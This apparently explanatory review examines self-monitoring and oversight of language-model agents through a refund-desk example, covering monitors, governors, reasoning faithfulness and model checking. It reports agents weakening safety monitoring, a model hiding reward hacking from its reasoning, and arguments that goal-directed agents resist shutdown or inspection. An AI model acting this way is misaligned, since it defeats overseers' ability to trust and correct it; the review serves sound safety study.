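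Training can improve some of this. Models rewarded partly for judging their own performance accurately became better at predicting it and at expressing their uncertainty. However, in one study that used only digit-manipulation tasks, long chains of reasoning raised accuracy but made it harder for models to tell their right answers from their wrong ones.

### Self-correction with and without outside feedback

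Papers often use "self-correction" both for a model rereading its own answer and for a model revising its answer after it is given outside feedback, such as a failed test. Outside feedback adds information that rereading does not provide, and the case for it is much stronger.

Rereading sometimes helps. Several studies in Liu and colleagues' survey found that prompts to reflect raised scores on reasoning tasks, and that training on examples of self-criticism improved accuracy and the quality of the criticism. But one study of small reasoning models, with fewer than about 7 to 9 billion parameters, found that reflection could make them worse, because they introduced new errors while correcting others. Reflection probably works best on slips that are easy to recognise, such as an arithmetic mistake or a skipped instruction. The refund agent can't work out how many rooms the guests used by reflecting,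 because that fact isn't in its context.

Other designs bring in evidence while the agent is running. One system for research agents uses a quick monitor to compare the agent's reasoning with the documents it has retrieved. If the two conflict, a slower monitor searches records of earlier experience for a correction. The quick monitor can therefore detect errors that the agent's reasoning alone would not reveal.

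*ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) compared plain ReAct with Reflexion, in which the agent also writes a reflection on its failures and uses it to revise its approach. Both agents ran on Gemini 2.0 Flash and worked through 20 simulated tasks in scheduling, travel, customer support and online shopping. Gupta reworded the requests, added irrelevant details and corrections, and made some tools fail.

| Measure | ReAct | Reflexion |
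|---|---|---|
| Success with the original wording | 97.5% | 96.3% |
| Success with heavier rewording | 90.0% | 86.3% |
| Recovery from tool faults | 38 of 47 (81%) | 35 of 52 (67%) |
| Extra tool calls after a fault | 1.2 | 1.8 |

The agent that reflected did worse on every measure. Gupta attributes its poorer recovery to its more complicated retry routine. This is plausible, since the right response to a timeout is usually to wait and try again. An agent that looks for a fault in its own reasoning may instead abandon a sound plan.

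The evidence is thin, though. Each success rate appears to come from 80 runs, so the gap under heavier rewording is only three runs. The difference in recovery is larger, but it would arise by chance about one time in eight if the two agents were equally good. Gemini 2.0 Flash is also an old model, and a current one might reflect better. Still, the result is evidence against the assumption that reflection can only help. Developers should test reflection against a simple retry rule on the tools their agent will use.

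### Asking a model about its internal state

If a model could accurately report what is going on inside it, a supervisor could ask the refund agent how sure it is and why it declined a claim. Researchers define introspection as access to information that comes from a model's internal states and that an outside observer couldn't obtain. An agent that summarises its own log isn't introspecting in this sense, because anyone else could read the same log.

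One kind of test is based on neurofeedback, in which people watch a measurement of their own brain activity and try to change it. Researchers show a model examples paired with scores computed from its internal activity, then ask it to predict the score for a new example or to shift its activity in a given direction. Models with about 8 billion and 70 billion parameters often did better than chance. But they could report or control only a small part of their activity, and success depended on how many examples they were given and whether the measured pattern had a clear meaning.

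In another kind of test, researchers insert a pattern that represents a known concept into a model's internal activity and ask whether the model detects anything unusual. Since the pattern never appears in the text, the model can't find it by rereading the prompt. Models sometimes identify the concept, but the ability is fragile. A separate study looked for introspection about knowledge of language and did not find it.

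In a third line of work, researchers ask models how much weight they gave to different factors in a decision. GPT-5 described how it weighted the factors about as accurately as people describe their own weighting, while GPT-4o did not show this ability. That is a quick improvement, so negative results from older models may not hold for newer ones. However, people explain their own decisions imperfectly, and an inaccurate explanation can sound as convincing as an accurate one.

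None of these experiments tests whether an agent can detect an ordinary mistake while making it, which is the ability a self-monitoring agent most needs. A misread booking, for example, is not a pattern that somebody has inserted. For now, staff on the refund desk should treat the agent's account of its reasons as a lead to check against the bookings. Liu and colleagues also warn that a model with better access to its own states might use it to evade oversight, for example by altering the signals that people monitor.

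### How much a monitor is worth

Suppose an agent makes an error on 2% of its steps, and any error it doesn't repair ruins the task. If errors are independent, the chance of finishing *n* steps correctly is

P(success) = (1 − *e*(1 − *c*))^*n*

where *e* is the error rate and *c* is the share of errors that a monitor catches and repairs. With no monitor, a 50-step task succeeds 36% of the time. A monitor that catches 80% of errors cuts the effective error rate to 0.4% per step and raises success to 82%. One that catches 30% raises it only to 49%. Real errors tend to come in clusters, and agents recover from some of them without help, so these figures illustrate the effect rather than predict it.

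The share of errors a monitor catches can easily fall from 80% to 30%. Suppose the refund agent makes two kinds of error: slips, such as copying the wrong booking number, and misreadings, such as mistaking two rooms for a duplicate. A second call to the same model, with the same context, might catch 80% of the slips but none of the misreadings, because it reads the entries in the same way. If five errors in eight are misreadings, it catches 30% of all errors. Repeating the call doesn't solve the problem, because even catching every slip would raise the agent's success rate only to 53%. Supplementing the original monitor with a check against the hotel's occupancy records that caught half of the misreadings would raise the success rate to 68%. A modest check that uses different information would therefore improve success more than perfecting the existing monitor's ability to catch slips.

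False alarms reduce these gains. If the monitor also flags 5% of correct steps, a 50-step run produces about 2.5 false alarms and, at the 80% catch rate, only 0.8 real ones, so about three in four alarms are false. If staff spend two minutes on each alarm, they spend about 82 hours per 1,000 runs checking correct steps.

The agent may also respond to a false alarm by changing a correct step and making it wrong. The last column of the table assumes that this happens with one in five false alarms.

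| Monitor | Errors caught | Success without false alarms | Success with false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 36% | 36% |
| Same model, same context | 30% | 49% | 30% |
| Same model plus hotel records | 61% | 68% | 41% |
| Strong independent monitor | 80% | 82% | 50% |

With these numbers, the monitor that shares the agent's blind spots leaves it worse off than no monitor at all. In general, monitoring raises the success rate only if it repairs more errors than it creates:

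*e* × *c* > (1 − *e*) × *f* × *b*

Here *f* is the share of correct steps that set off an alarm, and *b* is the chance that such an alarm makes the step wrong. The condition becomes harder to meet as the agent improves, because there are fewer errors to catch and more correct steps to disrupt. A monitor that helps one model may therefore make a more accurate model less reliable.

The easiest quantity to reduce is usually *b*. If an alarm makes the agent abandon its plan, every false alarm risks damage. If it only makes the agent ask the hotel how many rooms the guests used, a false alarm leads to one unnecessary question and leaves the plan unchanged. The monitor can then replace the method only when the answer contradicts what the agent believed.

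## Setting limits and keeping the power to intervene

A self-monitoring agent can ask the hotel about the rooms and drop a faulty method, but it still works within a goal and rules that other people chose. The travel company may want to freeze refunds during a fraud investigation, or start a new policy on Monday. Staff then need to change the goal or rules from outside the agent, and to know that the change has taken effect.

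### Five points where people can act

| Point | In a cognitive architecture such as Soar | In a language-model agent |
|---|---|---|
| The goal | An entry in working memory | A sentence in the instructions, or a record that the harness stores |
| A forbidden action | A rule that prohibits the operator | An instruction, training to refuse, or a harness rule that denies the tool |
| Approval | A condition of the rule that proposes the action | A harness rule that holds the tool call for a person |
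| Interruption | A pause between decision cycles | A pause between model calls |
| Something the agent has learned | Deleting the rule | Deleting a memory or a skill, or retraining the model |

Replacing the goal has cleaner effects in Soar than in a language-model agent that keeps its goal in the prompt. If a supervisor changes "settle the complaint" to "hold all refunds", Soar withdraws every proposal that depended on the old goal, though it doesn't undo actions already taken. In the language-model agent, the harness adds the new goal to a log that still contains the old one and every step taken towards it. Menon and colleagues found that, after such a change, several of their simulated fund managers kept the shares they had bought under the old goal.

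Fan and Lan propose that the stored record of an intention also state who has authority over it. On the refund desk, staff could change the goal, while a diagnosis of failure could prompt a change only to the method. A customer who writes "your task is now to issue vouchers" could not change the goal or the method.

Soar can't select a prohibited operator, whereas instructions and training only make a language model less likely to take a forbidden action. If training cut the chance of an unauthorised refund to one in 10,000 decisions, an agent that made 50,000 decisions a month would still issue about five. A harness that denies access to the refund tool would prevent those refunds, but it blocks only that tool, just as Soar's prohibition covers only one named operator. If the agent can also add credit to a customer's account, a ban on refunds doesn't stop it from giving money away. A coding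 agent with a general command line can reach the same result in more ways than anyone could list, so its developer does better to withhold the password it would need than to forbid particular commands.

An approval rule should add up everything the company has paid on a booking, because a rule that looks at one payment at a time lets two refunds of $120 past a $200 limit. Each approval should cover one booking, one amount and one recipient. The software should also recheck the facts just before paying, because the hotel may have credited the customer during the two days that staff took to answer. Staff also need enough time for each review. Someone who handles 60 requests an hour has one minute for each, which isn't long enough to ring a hotel, so sending more cases for approval can make each review worse.

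Current software has come closest to the older designs in how it handles interruption. Soar can stop between decisions with its goal, its picture of the situation and its current operator in working memory, where a supervisor can read and edit them. Among the frameworks that Fan and Lan reviewed, LangGraph can save the state of a run, interrupt it and resume it later. Microsoft Agent Framework and the OpenAI Agents SDK also let developers add approvals and cancel a run. But a single call to a reasoning model may last minutes, and although the harness can cancel the call, it has no partial decision for a supervisor to inspect and correct.

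A stop button also helps only if somebody notices the fault in time. Suppose an agent starts paying 100 invalid refunds a minute, each for $150, which is below the approval limit. If a supervisor takes ten minutes to react, the company loses $150,000. If the harness allowed only one refund every two minutes, the loss would be about $750. Ordinary code can enforce this rate limit without judging whether each refund is valid.

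A developer can easily remove something an agent has learned if it is stored as a separate item, such as a chunk in Soar or a memory or skill in a language-model agent. SkVM, a system in Fan and Lan's review, automates some of this. It turns skills into code, tracks their results over many runs, recompiles them after repeated failures and rolls back versions that perform worse. However, a skill that skips the approval step would look faster and no less successful, so its results wouldn't trigger a rollback. If the behaviour is in the model's parameters, the developer has to retrain the model or return to an earlier version, and returning to an earlier version also undoes every other change made since.

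### The model proposes and the governor authorises

Most of these controls rely on some component that the model can't overrule, which is the job of the governor in Fan and Lan's scheme. Their full version divides the agent's stored state *x* into seven parts: the active intention *i*, the workspace *w* (the limited material that the model works on), the memories, the skills, the estimates of uncertainty, the remaining budget, and any failure *q* that the agent is dealing with. One step then has three stages:

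*p* = LLM(*w*, *i*, *q*)

*a* = *G*(*x*, *p*)

*x*′ = *T*(*x*, *a*, *o*)

The model bases its proposal *p* on three parts of the state. The governor *G* checks the proposal against all seven parts before authorising an action *a*. Ordinary software, *T*, then updates the state using that action and its observed result *o*. *T* doesn't take the proposal as an input, so nothing the model writes can change the stored state unless the governor authorises it.

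Suppose the model proposes to refund $240. The governor finds no approval on record and selects a request to staff instead. If the model adds that a manager has already agreed, that claim is part of *p*, not *x*, so it doesn't affect the check. This protection disappears if the model can fill in the "approval given" field, because the governor would then be checking one of the model's statements against another. The field should change only when the approval system reports a staff member's decision.

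Every action that affects the outside world, including sending a message to a customer, also has to pass through the governor. If the harness treated closing a case as an action with its own conditions, such as a recorded finding that the claim is invalid, the governor could then prevent some of the wrongful refusals that a permission rule on the refund tool misses. It still couldn't detect whether an ordinary reply had discouraged a customer with a valid claim, because that requires judging what the text means.

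Jin, Jiao and Tong (2026), in *Agentao*, describe a harness built on this division. It applies the same permission system to built-in tools, plugins, outside services and helper agents, so installing a plugin doesn't quietly extend what the agent may do. They consider dangers such as the "confused deputy", a program that uses a legitimate power for the wrong person or purpose. They want the harness to "fail closed" on irreversible actions, refusing to act when a check can't be completed. They claim no formal guarantee of safety, and their paper presents a design but doesn't report a measured reduction in harm.

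A confused deputy is hard to catch with permissions alone. A check based only on "refund $240 to customer-1" can confirm that the agent may issue refunds, but not that this refund serves the complaint it is working on. Confirming the refund's purpose requires a record of what the agent intends, which cognitive architectures have and permission systems usually lack. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) observes that work on cognitive architectures rarely deals with security, and that security work rarely considers an agent's cognitive structure. In Soar, a cognitive architecture, any matching entry in working memory satisfies a rule that requires approval, whoever supplied the entry, unless the developer adds a test of its source. ArbiterOS, which comes from security work and is described in the same paper, treats the language model as a "Probabilistic CPU" under a governor, with a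 formal set of instructions.

Fan and Lan found one system, Cognitive Control Architecture, that partly joins the two. It keeps a graph of what the agent is supposed to do. If the agent's actions depart from the graph, the system runs increasingly thorough checks to determine whether to intervene. It covers only security and doesn't manage an intention from start to finish, including when to suspend it or hand it to someone else.

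### Whether the governor should learn

At the top level of Fan and Lan's scale, outcomes also change the governor's own settings. That makes sense for choosing which memories to keep, but it would often be a fault in setting limits. Suppose the governor raises the refund threshold from $200 to $400 because staff have approved 500 refunds in a row. The staff may have been careless, or the customers may all have been honest. Either way, the company set the threshold to catch a rare bad claim, and a long run of approvals is weak evidence of how much that claim will cost. A safer rule would let the governor add checks based on experience but require a named person to remove one.

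Fan and Lan recommend that developers move intentions, budgets, uncertainty and recovery into explicit records before letting the agent learn memories and skills. If an agent learns a shortcut while these exist only in its prompts, nobody can audit the conditions under which the shortcut is safe.

In October 2026 OpenAI reported that agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. If the agents could change the monitoring with the access they needed for ordinary work, a governor outside the model that denied such changes would have stopped them, however they interpreted their instructions. But if they could also edit the governor's settings, they might have weakened it in the same way. So a governor needs credentials that the agent doesn't hold, and a person should approve any change to the governor or the monitoring. This would slow down some legitimate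 maintenance, which seems acceptable.

The case for an explicit governor still rests more on reasoning of this kind than on experiments. Fan and Lan's review shows that such designs are feasible but doesn't show that they make agents more reliable. A governor can also do harm by interrupting work that would have ended correctly.

### Goals and reasoning in plain language

A governor restricts an agent's actions, whatever its aims are. Several alignment proposals from 2022 to 2024 were instead meant to make an agent's aims or reasoning easier to trust. Alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people want.

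Seth Herd had spent about two decades studying how the brain controls its own thinking when early language-model agents such as AutoGPT appeared. In *Capabilities and alignment of LLM cognitive architectures*, Herd (2023) argued that people could give these agents goals in ordinary English, and that GPT-4 already balanced practical and ethical goals much as a well-informed person does. A user could list "avoid harm" and "accept correction" beside the task. The harness could keep putting these goals back into the context and alert a person when a plan seemed to conflict with them. Because the agent would also plan in English, people could read its plans. Herd expected companies to build such agents anyway, so making them safer this way would take little extra work. This is an advantage over methods that require a laboratory to train its models differently.

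Herd's forecast of how agents would be designed was largely right, since most agents in 2026 have a language model at the centre and take their goals in English. But he expected deliberation to happen in the scripts around the model because, he wrote, a language model alone gets a single pass to make a decision and can't stop to consider it. Reasoning models now deliberate at length inside one call, so developers have fewer natural places to insert a check than Herd's account suggests.

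The most serious objection is that an opaque model still does the thinking. Herd accepted that nobody knows how much processing lies behind each sentence, and that training might lead a model to hide information in its text. A readable plan helps a supervisor only if the model's actions depend on it. Capable agents would also produce far more text than people could read, so Herd expected to need tools to find the dangerous parts. If those tools are language models too, the supervisor has to rely on a second opaque system to check the first.

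Learning causes a different problem because it can change what a goal means without changing its wording. "Treat customers fairly" may lead to different decisions once the agent has stored thousands of cases and uses them to interpret "fairly". Herd said that his approach didn't solve this, and suggested adding a goal of keeping the other goals stable. He noted in a footnote that an agent with that goal has a reason to resist people who inspect it, since they may decide to change its goals.

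### Dividing the work among limited systems

Other researchers thought safety should determine the architecture from the start. In 2022 Eric Drexler, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed an "open agency" model that divides an agent's work into stages. Some systems propose plans, others help people evaluate and choose between them, others carry out the chosen plan, and a final stage assesses the result. In 2023, advocates of what they called safety-first cognitive architectures extended this approach to memory and reasoning. They wanted to keep memory outside the model, where people could edit it, and to restrict each model's knowledge, running time and powers. They compared this to a company whose head can read and change every employee's work.

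On the refund desk, one model would read the complaint, another would draft the payment, and neither could approve it. This limits what a single faulty component can do, provided the components don't share faults, as two copies of one model might. The design's advocates acknowledged that it leaves each model's reasoning opaque. It can still be worth having, because a supervisor can at least see what passes between components.

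Parts of this proposal, such as separate reviewers and helper agents with restricted tools, are now common practice. But developers often adopt them to get better results, and may give every helper the same broad access. A more ambitious version by David Dalrymple led to Safeguarded AI, a British government research programme that seeks mathematical guarantees about what an AI system will do.

### Keeping the reasoning human

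Conjecture, an AI safety company founded in 2022, wanted to limit the reasoning itself. Its *Cognitive Emulation* (2023) called for systems that are good at a task for the same reasons people are, and that imitate the logic of human thought rather than the neurons. Developers would build these systems from parts they understood, use as few opaque components as possible, and keep track of where those were. Conjecture used the term "Magic" for any computation that works without anyone knowing how. Because developers would understand the system, they could predict its abilities and keep them at roughly human level, where laws and workplace rules already work tolerably well.

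The proposal's test was that it should be possible to replace the people in any arrangement with these systems without drastically changing how the arrangement behaves. This is a demanding standard for the refund desk, which would behave differently even if each artificial supervisor reasoned just as a person does. Human supervisors are slow, get tired, and make different mistakes from one another. A thousand copies of one artificial supervisor would work at any hour and all make the same mistakes, so a customer who found a wording that fooled one copy could fool them all.

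Conjecture also acknowledged other limits. It saw people as familiar rather than inherently safe, and it expected that careless or malicious users could misuse the systems. It admitted that this was a slower route to powerful AI, and noted that the chess program AlphaZero is simpler and stronger than Deep Blue, which needed much more human design. Sutton makes the same objection to hand-built designs. Conjecture accepted less powerful systems in exchange for understanding them, but a company that makes this choice has to compete with companies that don't.

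Conjecture withheld most technical details because it feared helping others build dangerous systems. *A response to Conjecture’s CoEm proposal* pointed out that outsiders would then have to take the system's safety on trust, as they do with the opaque models it was meant to replace. News that the design worked might also encourage other developers to copy it without the same caution. The motive for secrecy was understandable, but secrecy conflicted with the proposal's main attraction, which was that people could check how the system worked.

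The idea later became more practical. Conjecture's *An introduction to Cognitive Emulation* described training language models for specific, predictable tasks and using them sparingly within systems assembled from components. In *A Roadmap for Cognitive Software and A Humanist Future of AI*, Leahy and Alfour (2024) presented AI as a software problem. They defined "cognitive software" as programs for work that today needs written instructions and a capable intern, and wanted engineers to develop, test and maintain these programs as carefully as other important software. They objected that nobody can test one part of a neural network in isolation, and that fixing one fault often causes another, unpredicted one.

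Their best argument was about responsibility. If somebody added a line of code to a social network that made members of an ethnic minority less visible, a court could find the line and the person who wrote it. But if a neural network learned to do the same thing, the company could blame the algorithm. Similarly, if the refund desk's approval condition is in ordinary code, the company's records would show who removed it and when, but there would be no such entry if a model gradually became more likely to pay refunds.

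In March 2026 Connor Leahy, Conjecture's founder and leader, announced that the project was ending and joined ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns against the development of superintelligence. Anyone interested in Conjecture's method can still work from its principles, but without the organisation that meant to demonstrate them. The company's end doesn't show that the method was wrong.

### Limits as costs

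LeCun's 2022 design builds limits into the cost, which is the quantity the agent minimises when it plans. The designers write some cost terms by hand, and learning can't change them. A separate part, the critic, learns to predict future costs. A limit on refunds would be a fixed term that adds a large penalty to any predicted future in which the company pays a refund without approval.

This answers part of the worry about learning, because experience can't rewrite the cost term. But a planner can trade one cost against another. If leaving the complaint open costs 10 and paying without approval costs 8, the agent pays. Raising the second cost to 1,000 may not prevent this. If the planner multiplies each cost by its probability, and wrongly puts the chance that a payment lacks approval at 0.5%, the expected cost is 5, and the agent still pays. Soar's prohibitions don't allow such a trade, though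 they also depend on Soar recognising the situation correctly.

The fixed terms also depend on parts that learn, because they measure a predicted state as represented by a neural network. If retraining changed how the network represents an approved refund, the same formula could start measuring something else. A term that was wrong from the beginning stays wrong until a person changes it. If the designers wrote "no open complaints" as the goal, the agent could satisfy it by closing every complaint unanswered. This could happen whether the goal is a sentence, a working-memory entry or a cost, but an explicit goal gives people a better chance of spotting the mistake before the agent acts on it.

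The robot experiments with V-JEPA 2 tested LeCun's approach to planning but not to safety, because their cost function measured only the distance from the desired result. The fixed safety terms still need to be tested in a situation where breaking a limit would help the agent finish its task.

### Human-like motives

Imitating or omitting human motives might seem a more promising way to make an agent safe than imitating human reasoning. Jeff Hawkins, founder of the brain-research company Numenta, argued for omitting them in *A Thousand Brains* (2021). In his account, intelligence comes mainly from the neocortex, the brain's outer layer, which learns a model of the world, while fear, hunger and the desire for status come from older parts of the brain. A machine modelled on the neocortex would therefore have no desire to survive or to dominate anyone unless its designers added one.

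Steven Byrnes, a researcher who studies the safety of brain-like AI, accepts a similar division between a part that learns and a part that steers, but he disagrees about what follows from it. A map is harmless because it does nothing, but an agent has to choose actions, so something must make it prefer some outcomes to others. Once it has a lasting goal, it may acquire a reason to avoid being switched off, even if nobody built in a fear of death, because it can't achieve the goal while it is off. Hawkins would reply that people can simply choose the goal, but Byrnes thinks that choosing it and getting the agent to adopt it as intended are most of the problem.

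Copying the steering part as well would require knowing how the brain produces sympathy, guilt and a concern for what others think. Byrnes argues that researchers understand this much less than they may need to, and that they could learn to build the intelligent part first. That would produce a capable agent without the social instincts that restrain most people. Even a successful copy would include motives that cause trouble at work. An agent that disliked conflict might approve doubtful claims from angry customers, and one that cared about its reputation might hide its mistakes.

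Byrnes has the stronger argument about agents, though neither he nor Hawkins was writing about language models with tools. Those models learn from human writing, so they can express human motives without having the brain mechanisms either writer describes. A travel company can't tell what motives are behind a model's polite reply, and it already requires a second signature on large payments by employees, even though their motives are fully human.

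## Reading the agent's record and proving properties of its rules

A company can still examine an agent's record and rules when it can't tell what motives lie behind the agent's reply. After the agent pays a refund, staff can read in the record how it reached that decision. Before the agent goes into service, a developer can check whether its rules would ever allow a refund that the company forbids. Both methods work well on rules but much less well on whatever a language model contributes.

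### What a trace of rules records

A Soar rule fires once for each set of working-memory entries that satisfies its conditions. In Laird's example, a rule for unstacking blocks fires three times if three blocks qualify, and proposes three operators. A developer can log every firing with the entries that caused it. For the $240 refund, the log would show that the rule proposing issue-refund matched a confirmed identity, a duplicate booking and an approval. It would also show that Soar had no other operator to choose from, and identify the rule that then sent the payment command.

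This log shows what caused the payment. The rule fired because those entries matched, so without the approval Soar would not have proposed the refund. A developer can check this by deleting the approval and running the case again. Soar also reruns its decision procedure after each wave of rules that carries out an operator, so it would drop the operator if the approval were removed partway through. However, it could not recall a payment command it had already sent.

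The trace explains only part of why the agent acted. A supervisor can't learn from it whether the hotel really charged twice or why somebody wrote the rule. If learned numeric preferences settled a choice, the trace contains the numbers but not the months of rewards that produced them. It may also be far too long to read. Soar's hand-written rules took about 27,000 decision cycles to solve a water-jug puzzle, and even a perfect record of those cycles is of little use to someone with ten minutes. A practical tool would start from the payment and work backwards through only the rule firings it depended on, much as chunking does when it builds a rule.

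### What written reasoning records

A harness can also save a language model's written reasoning, which is usually much easier to read than a rule trace. The reasoning is faithful if it reflects what led to the answer. It can influence the answer, but the answer also depends on calculations inside the network that nobody can read, and a model may write a plausible justification for a choice it would have made anyway.

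Anthropic's researchers treat such reasoning cautiously when they investigate models that have misbehaved. They want to know whether a model missed the harm or recognised it and carried on, since the two faults need different safeguards. To find out, they also consider which alternatives the model had and whether its behaviour changes in similar runs.

An accident at Google showed how training can make reasoning less faithful. Developers often penalise a model in training for reward hacking, or taking a shortcut that earns a high score without doing the task as intended. In one small training run, the penalty also reached the model's written reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), says that the share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the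 end.

Over the same run, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26%. Anyone monitoring the model by searching for those words would have concluded that hacking had fallen by more than half. If the signs in the solutions track the true number of shortcuts, for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were about 126 at the end. Of these, the number mentioned in the reasoning fell from 89 to 80, and the number not mentioned rose from 11 to 46.

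In a comparable run where the penalty no longer took the reasoning into account, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the model's silence about hacking. It doesn't show that the model meant to deceive anyone, because training would favour less incriminating text whether or not the model had that aim. The run was small and didn't contribute to any model that Google released.

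Even at the end of that run, the model mentioned nearly two thirds of its shortcuts, so written reasoning is still worth reading for admissions, which are strong leads. Finding none is weak evidence that nothing went wrong, and how weak depends on the model. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro is unusually good at controlling what appears in its reasoning, and that nobody knew this at its release because the benchmark that measures it didn't exist yet.

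### Testing whether the record controls the action

Instead of relying on a model's explanation, researchers can change the agent's stored state and watch what it does. On the refund desk, a developer could change the approval entry from "given" to "refused" and leave everything else alone. If the agent still pays, the entry doesn't control the payment. The developer could then change something irrelevant, such as the hotel's name, and check that the action stays the same.

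*Causal state binding predicts action control in language agents* (Jia, 2026) reports large-scale tests of this kind. In each trial, a model had to pick one of six actions, such as choosing option A, vetoing or deferring. The right action depended on one field in the agent's state. The scoring program set that action in advance and did not show it to the model. With the field present, Qwen2.5-32B chose correctly 99.8% of the time. When Jia removed only that field, accuracy fell to 3.7%.

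The fall is less impressive than it looks, because nothing else in the prompt indicated which action was right. Jia also ran a test that is more useful for oversight, replacing the field with one from a different case. GPT-5.4 mini followed the wrong case's field 95.8% of the time, and Qwen3-Max did so 53.3% of the time, so the stored state controlled the action in those trials even though it belonged to another case. A refund agent with this weakness would pay one customer because another customer's refund had been approved. Jia then added a check in ordinary code that deferred the decision if the field belonged to another case, which cut the error to 3.3% for both models without an extra model call.

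The results also had some value outside these artificial choices. Jia asked six models to find which files in a software project needed changing to fix each of 300 reported bugs. A statistical model predicted success from the agent's confidence, its consistency and the difficulty of the search. Given a random success and a random failure, it ranked the success higher 87.3% of the time. Adding a score for how closely the agent's actions followed the deciding state raised this to 93.5%.

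Such tests show whether changing a particular entry changes the action, which is enough to find out whether an approval field has any effect. Jia states that they don't show that a trace reveals the model's inner workings. They also can't establish that the model's written explanation of its decision is true.

### When a language model fills one slot

Many practical designs combine the two kinds of record. Rules decide about the refund, but a language model reads the customer's message and fills in the reason for the request. The trace might then contain these entries:

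| Entry | Source | How staff can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Reason: duplicate booking | Language model, from "you took the money for Lisbon twice" | Read the whole message and judge |
| Amount: $240 | Booking system | Look it up |
| Over the limit | Rule comparing $240 with $200 | Repeat the comparison |
| Approval: given | Approval system | Ask the member of staff named |
| Operator: issue-refund | Rule matching the entries above | Compare the entries with its conditions |

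Staff can trace the last entry back through the others to the first, where the explanation stops. The trace shows that the agent paid because the recorded reason was "duplicate booking", and that this reason was recorded because the model produced those words. If the customer had cancelled and was complaining about the cancellation fee, every rule would have fired correctly on a false entry.

One such slot does limited damage, but errors add up across several. If a model fills three slots and gets each wrong 3% of the time, independently, about 9% of traces will contain at least one false entry, and those traces will look like the rest. Each entry should therefore include its source. Entries from a language model should also include the customer's exact words, the model version and, where the design provides them, the probabilities of alternative readings. Staff who doubt an entry can then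 reread the message, or remove a sentence from it and see whether the model's answer changes. Removing a sentence is an experiment on the model, though, and takes more work than reading a rule.

### Checking every state of the refund rule

A trace covers only what has already happened, and testing covers only the cases that somebody thought to run. To find out what else an agent could do, a developer can use model checking, for which Edmund Clarke, Allen Emerson and Joseph Sifakis received the 2007 Turing Award. The "model" here is a formal description of the system, such as its possible states and the steps between them, not a language model. *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (2024) describes the method as checking a logical property against all of the system's possible executions.

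The refund rule is small enough to check by hand. Suppose it depends on four yes-or-no facts: whether the customer has requested a refund, whether the agent has verified their identity, whether the amount is over $200, and whether there is an approval on record. The rule is

permit refund = requested ∧ verified ∧ (not over $200 ∨ approved)

where ∧ means "and" and ∨ means "or". Four such facts give 2⁴ = 16 states. In 12 of them, either the request or the verified identity is missing, so the rule refuses. These are the other four:

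| Over $200 | Approval on record | Refund permitted |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | Yes |
| No | Yes | Yes |
| Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Yes | No | No |

The rule permits a refund in three of the 16 states, and none of the three involves a refund over $200 without approval. Engineers would write this property as □¬(refund ∧ over $200 ∧ ¬approved), where □ means "at every moment", ¬ means "not" and ∧ means "and". Provided that every payment has to pass the governor that enforces the rule, the property holds whatever the language model proposes, even if the model is badly trained or a customer persuades it to propose a refund that breaks the rule.

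A model checker also follows the steps from one state to the next, so it examines only the states the system can reach. If staff consider only large requests from verified customers, six of the 16 states can arise before the first payment. Following the steps reveals faults in the order of events, which the table can't show. Suppose a payment leaves all four facts unchanged. After a request, an identity check and a refund, the rule still permits another refund, so the agent could pay again. To catch this, the developer adds a fifth fact, "already paid", and the property that no second payment follows the first. The checker then reports the sequence that violates this property, called a counterexample.

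The repair is for a payment to cancel both the request and its approval. If it cancels only the request, the old approval stays on record, and the rule lets through the same customer's next large refund. The original property still holds, because it only requires an approval to be on record. The company meant that each refund needed its own approval, but nobody had written that down.

The proof also covers only the recorded approval, not what staff actually decided. If the language model can write to that field and wrongly records an approval, the rule permits the refund and no property is violated. A developer can expose this problem by adding another fact, "staff approved", that only a person can make true. The checker then finds a violation in four steps: the request arrives, the agent verifies the customer, the model records an approval, and the agent pays. Model checking therefore helps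 developers find which fields the language model must not be able to change.

### Proofs about beliefs and intentions

In *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2013) verify belief-desire-intention programs. The difference between what an agent has on record and what is true is central to their approach. Nobody can model the whole physical world accurately enough to prove that nothing bad will ever happen (□¬bad), so they prove a more modest property, □**B**¬bad, where **B** means "the agent believes". Such a proof can establish that the agent never deliberately makes a choice it believes to be unsafe.

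Their tool, AJPF, checks the program itself rather than a simplified model of it. It runs the program on a modified Java virtual machine that can return to earlier points and explore every other path. Whenever the program reads its sensors, the tool tries all the relevant combinations of readings, so the result doesn't depend on assumptions about how the world behaves. This is typically much slower than checking a model.

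In one example, Dennis and colleagues consider a robot searching for a trapped person in a collapsed building, represented as a three-by-three grid. They proved automatically that if the robot believes it can leave, it believes either that it has found the person or that the area is empty. They also proved that if it never believes it sees anyone, it will eventually believe that it has visited all nine squares.

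Neither result guarantees a rescue. The proof that the robot finds the person depends on assuming that its sensors and motors work correctly and that the person stays still. If the person can move, the proof fails, because they could keep entering squares that the robot has already searched. An advantage of the method is that these assumptions are stated openly, whereas in a detailed simulation of the world they might be buried in the code. For the refund agent, the equivalent of a working sensor is a correct reading of the customer's message.

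A second robot lifts the rubble. Dennis and colleagues proved that if this robot believes a person is at a certain place, it will eventually either intend to free them or believe that they are free. This property guarantees that something good will happen, whereas the refund rule only prevents something bad.

A governor around a language model can provide the second kind of guarantee but not, by itself, the first. The proof about the refund rule holds whatever the model proposes, so a model that never proposed a refund would still satisfy the rule. The lifting robot's program, by contrast, contains the plan that makes it act, so a checker can examine that plan, which is an advantage of belief-desire-intention programs. A developer can recover some of this advantage in a harness by adding a timer that refers any open case to staff after, say, two days, because the timer is ordinary code that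 a checker can examine.

### Verifying a Soar copilot

Bhattacharyya, Davis and colleagues (2021), in *Assuring Increasingly Autonomous Systems in Human-Machine Teams*, applied model checking to a Soar agent that acts as copilot on a small passenger aircraft. In one scenario, tall buildings make the satellite navigation unreliable. The agent detects that the satellite position differs from those given by two other sensors and warns the pilot, who accepts or rejects the diagnosis. In the other, a damaged vehicle blocks the landing pad, and the agent suggests alternatives. The pilot always makes the final decision.

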